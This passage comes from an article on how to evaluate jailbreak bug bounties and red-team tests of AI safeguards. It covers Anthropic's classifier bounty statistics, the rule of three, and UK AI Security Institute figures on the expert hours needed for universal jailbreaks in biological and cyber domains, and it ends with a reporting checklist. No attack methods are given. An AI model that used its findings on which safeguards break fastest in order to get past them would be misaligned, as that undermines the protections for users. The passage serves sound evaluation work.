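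Anthropic also points out that the one attack on the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the fastest find on any of the other three systems. But the fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The hours spent are a better guide to what the production result supports. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found no universal jailbreak. At most 57 people could have spent 30 hours each, so the rule of three can't set an upper limit below about 5% on the share of attackers who would succeed with that much effort. The only universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. At most 17 people could have spent that long on the production system, so the limit for that much effort can't be below about 16%.

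The two-stage system shows why it matters who the attackers are. In 569,000 queries, bounty participants found no attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But Anthropic reports in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's result was correct for its participants but would have been wrong as a claim about all attackers.

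### Expert hours to a break

When every system eventually breaks, reporting how long experts took to break each one is more useful than reporting that no one has broken it yet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. It also reports that, for two systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers to requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The first break used a publicly known weakness, whereas the second needed a new method.

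The time depends heavily on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the institute's red team, gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who quotes only the biological figure describes the best-defended part of the system.

Later figures are similar. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, says the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to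 find similar ones.

Seven expert hours can't be compared directly with the thousands of hours in Anthropic's bounties, because an expert's hour is worth more and can contain far more attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's team using its own algorithm to send thousands of automated questions to one unnamed system. Organisers who report expert time should therefore also report the number of automated attempts and the computing those attempts used.

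A single measured time to a break is also a sample of one. If a team is equally likely to succeed in any hour, a break after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about two hours to nearly 300. Several teams working separately would narrow this range. If they all fail, a version of the rule of three applies, and the average time to a break is probably at least a third of the total hours worked. For example, if five equally skilled teams each fail for 40 hours, the average is probably at least 67 hours or so. This assumes that the chance of success doesn't change with time, which is doubtful if experts try their best ideas early or need weeks to understand a system.

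### What a stronger claim costs

Anthropic paid $95,000 in the invited test, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours. To show that fewer than 1% of similar attackers could succeed in 30 hours, an organiser would need 300 people to each work that long and all fail. Those 9,000 hours would cost about $180,000 at Anthropic's rate, but $900,000 at a hypothetical professional rate of $100 an hour. Showing that fewer than 0.1% could succeed would cost ten times as much.

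Few organisers can afford this, and the money may be better spent on supporting a narrower claim. Thirty proven experts working 30 hours each would cost $90,000 at the professional rate. If they all failed, the organiser could say that probably fewer than one in ten such experts would succeed in that time. A developer would learn more about the attackers it should worry about from this claim than from one about hundreds of thousands of attempts.

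### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in any report that uses a contest to support a safety claim:

- **System:** the model version, the filters in place, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, and any differences from the version on sale.
- **Claim:** the behaviours it covers, the definition of success, and the kind of attacker and amount of effort it applies to.
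- **Attackers:** how many applied, received an invitation, made an attempt and met a threshold for serious effort that the organiser set in advance, and how many of these attacked each model and cell.
- **Recruitment:** how the organiser found and screened people, their relevant experience, what they could earn, and which tools they could use.
- **Effort:** attempts and hours per attacker, including those who found nothing, with the median, the top share and the effective number of contributors.
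- **Breaks:** the number of submissions, cells and attack families, how many different people found them, and how long each find took.
- **Judging:** the error rate in both directions, the number of successful appeals, and how often accepted attacks worked again.
- **Uncertainty:** a range from resampling attackers or, if nobody succeeded, the rule-of-three limit with a statement of what n counts.
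- **Timing:** the opening and closing dates, when the organiser set them, and any changes to the prizes, rules or system during the contest.
- **Outside evidence:** breaks that experts, automated attackers or users found outside the contest.
- **Repairs:** what the developer fixed afterwards, and whether anyone attacked the repaired system.
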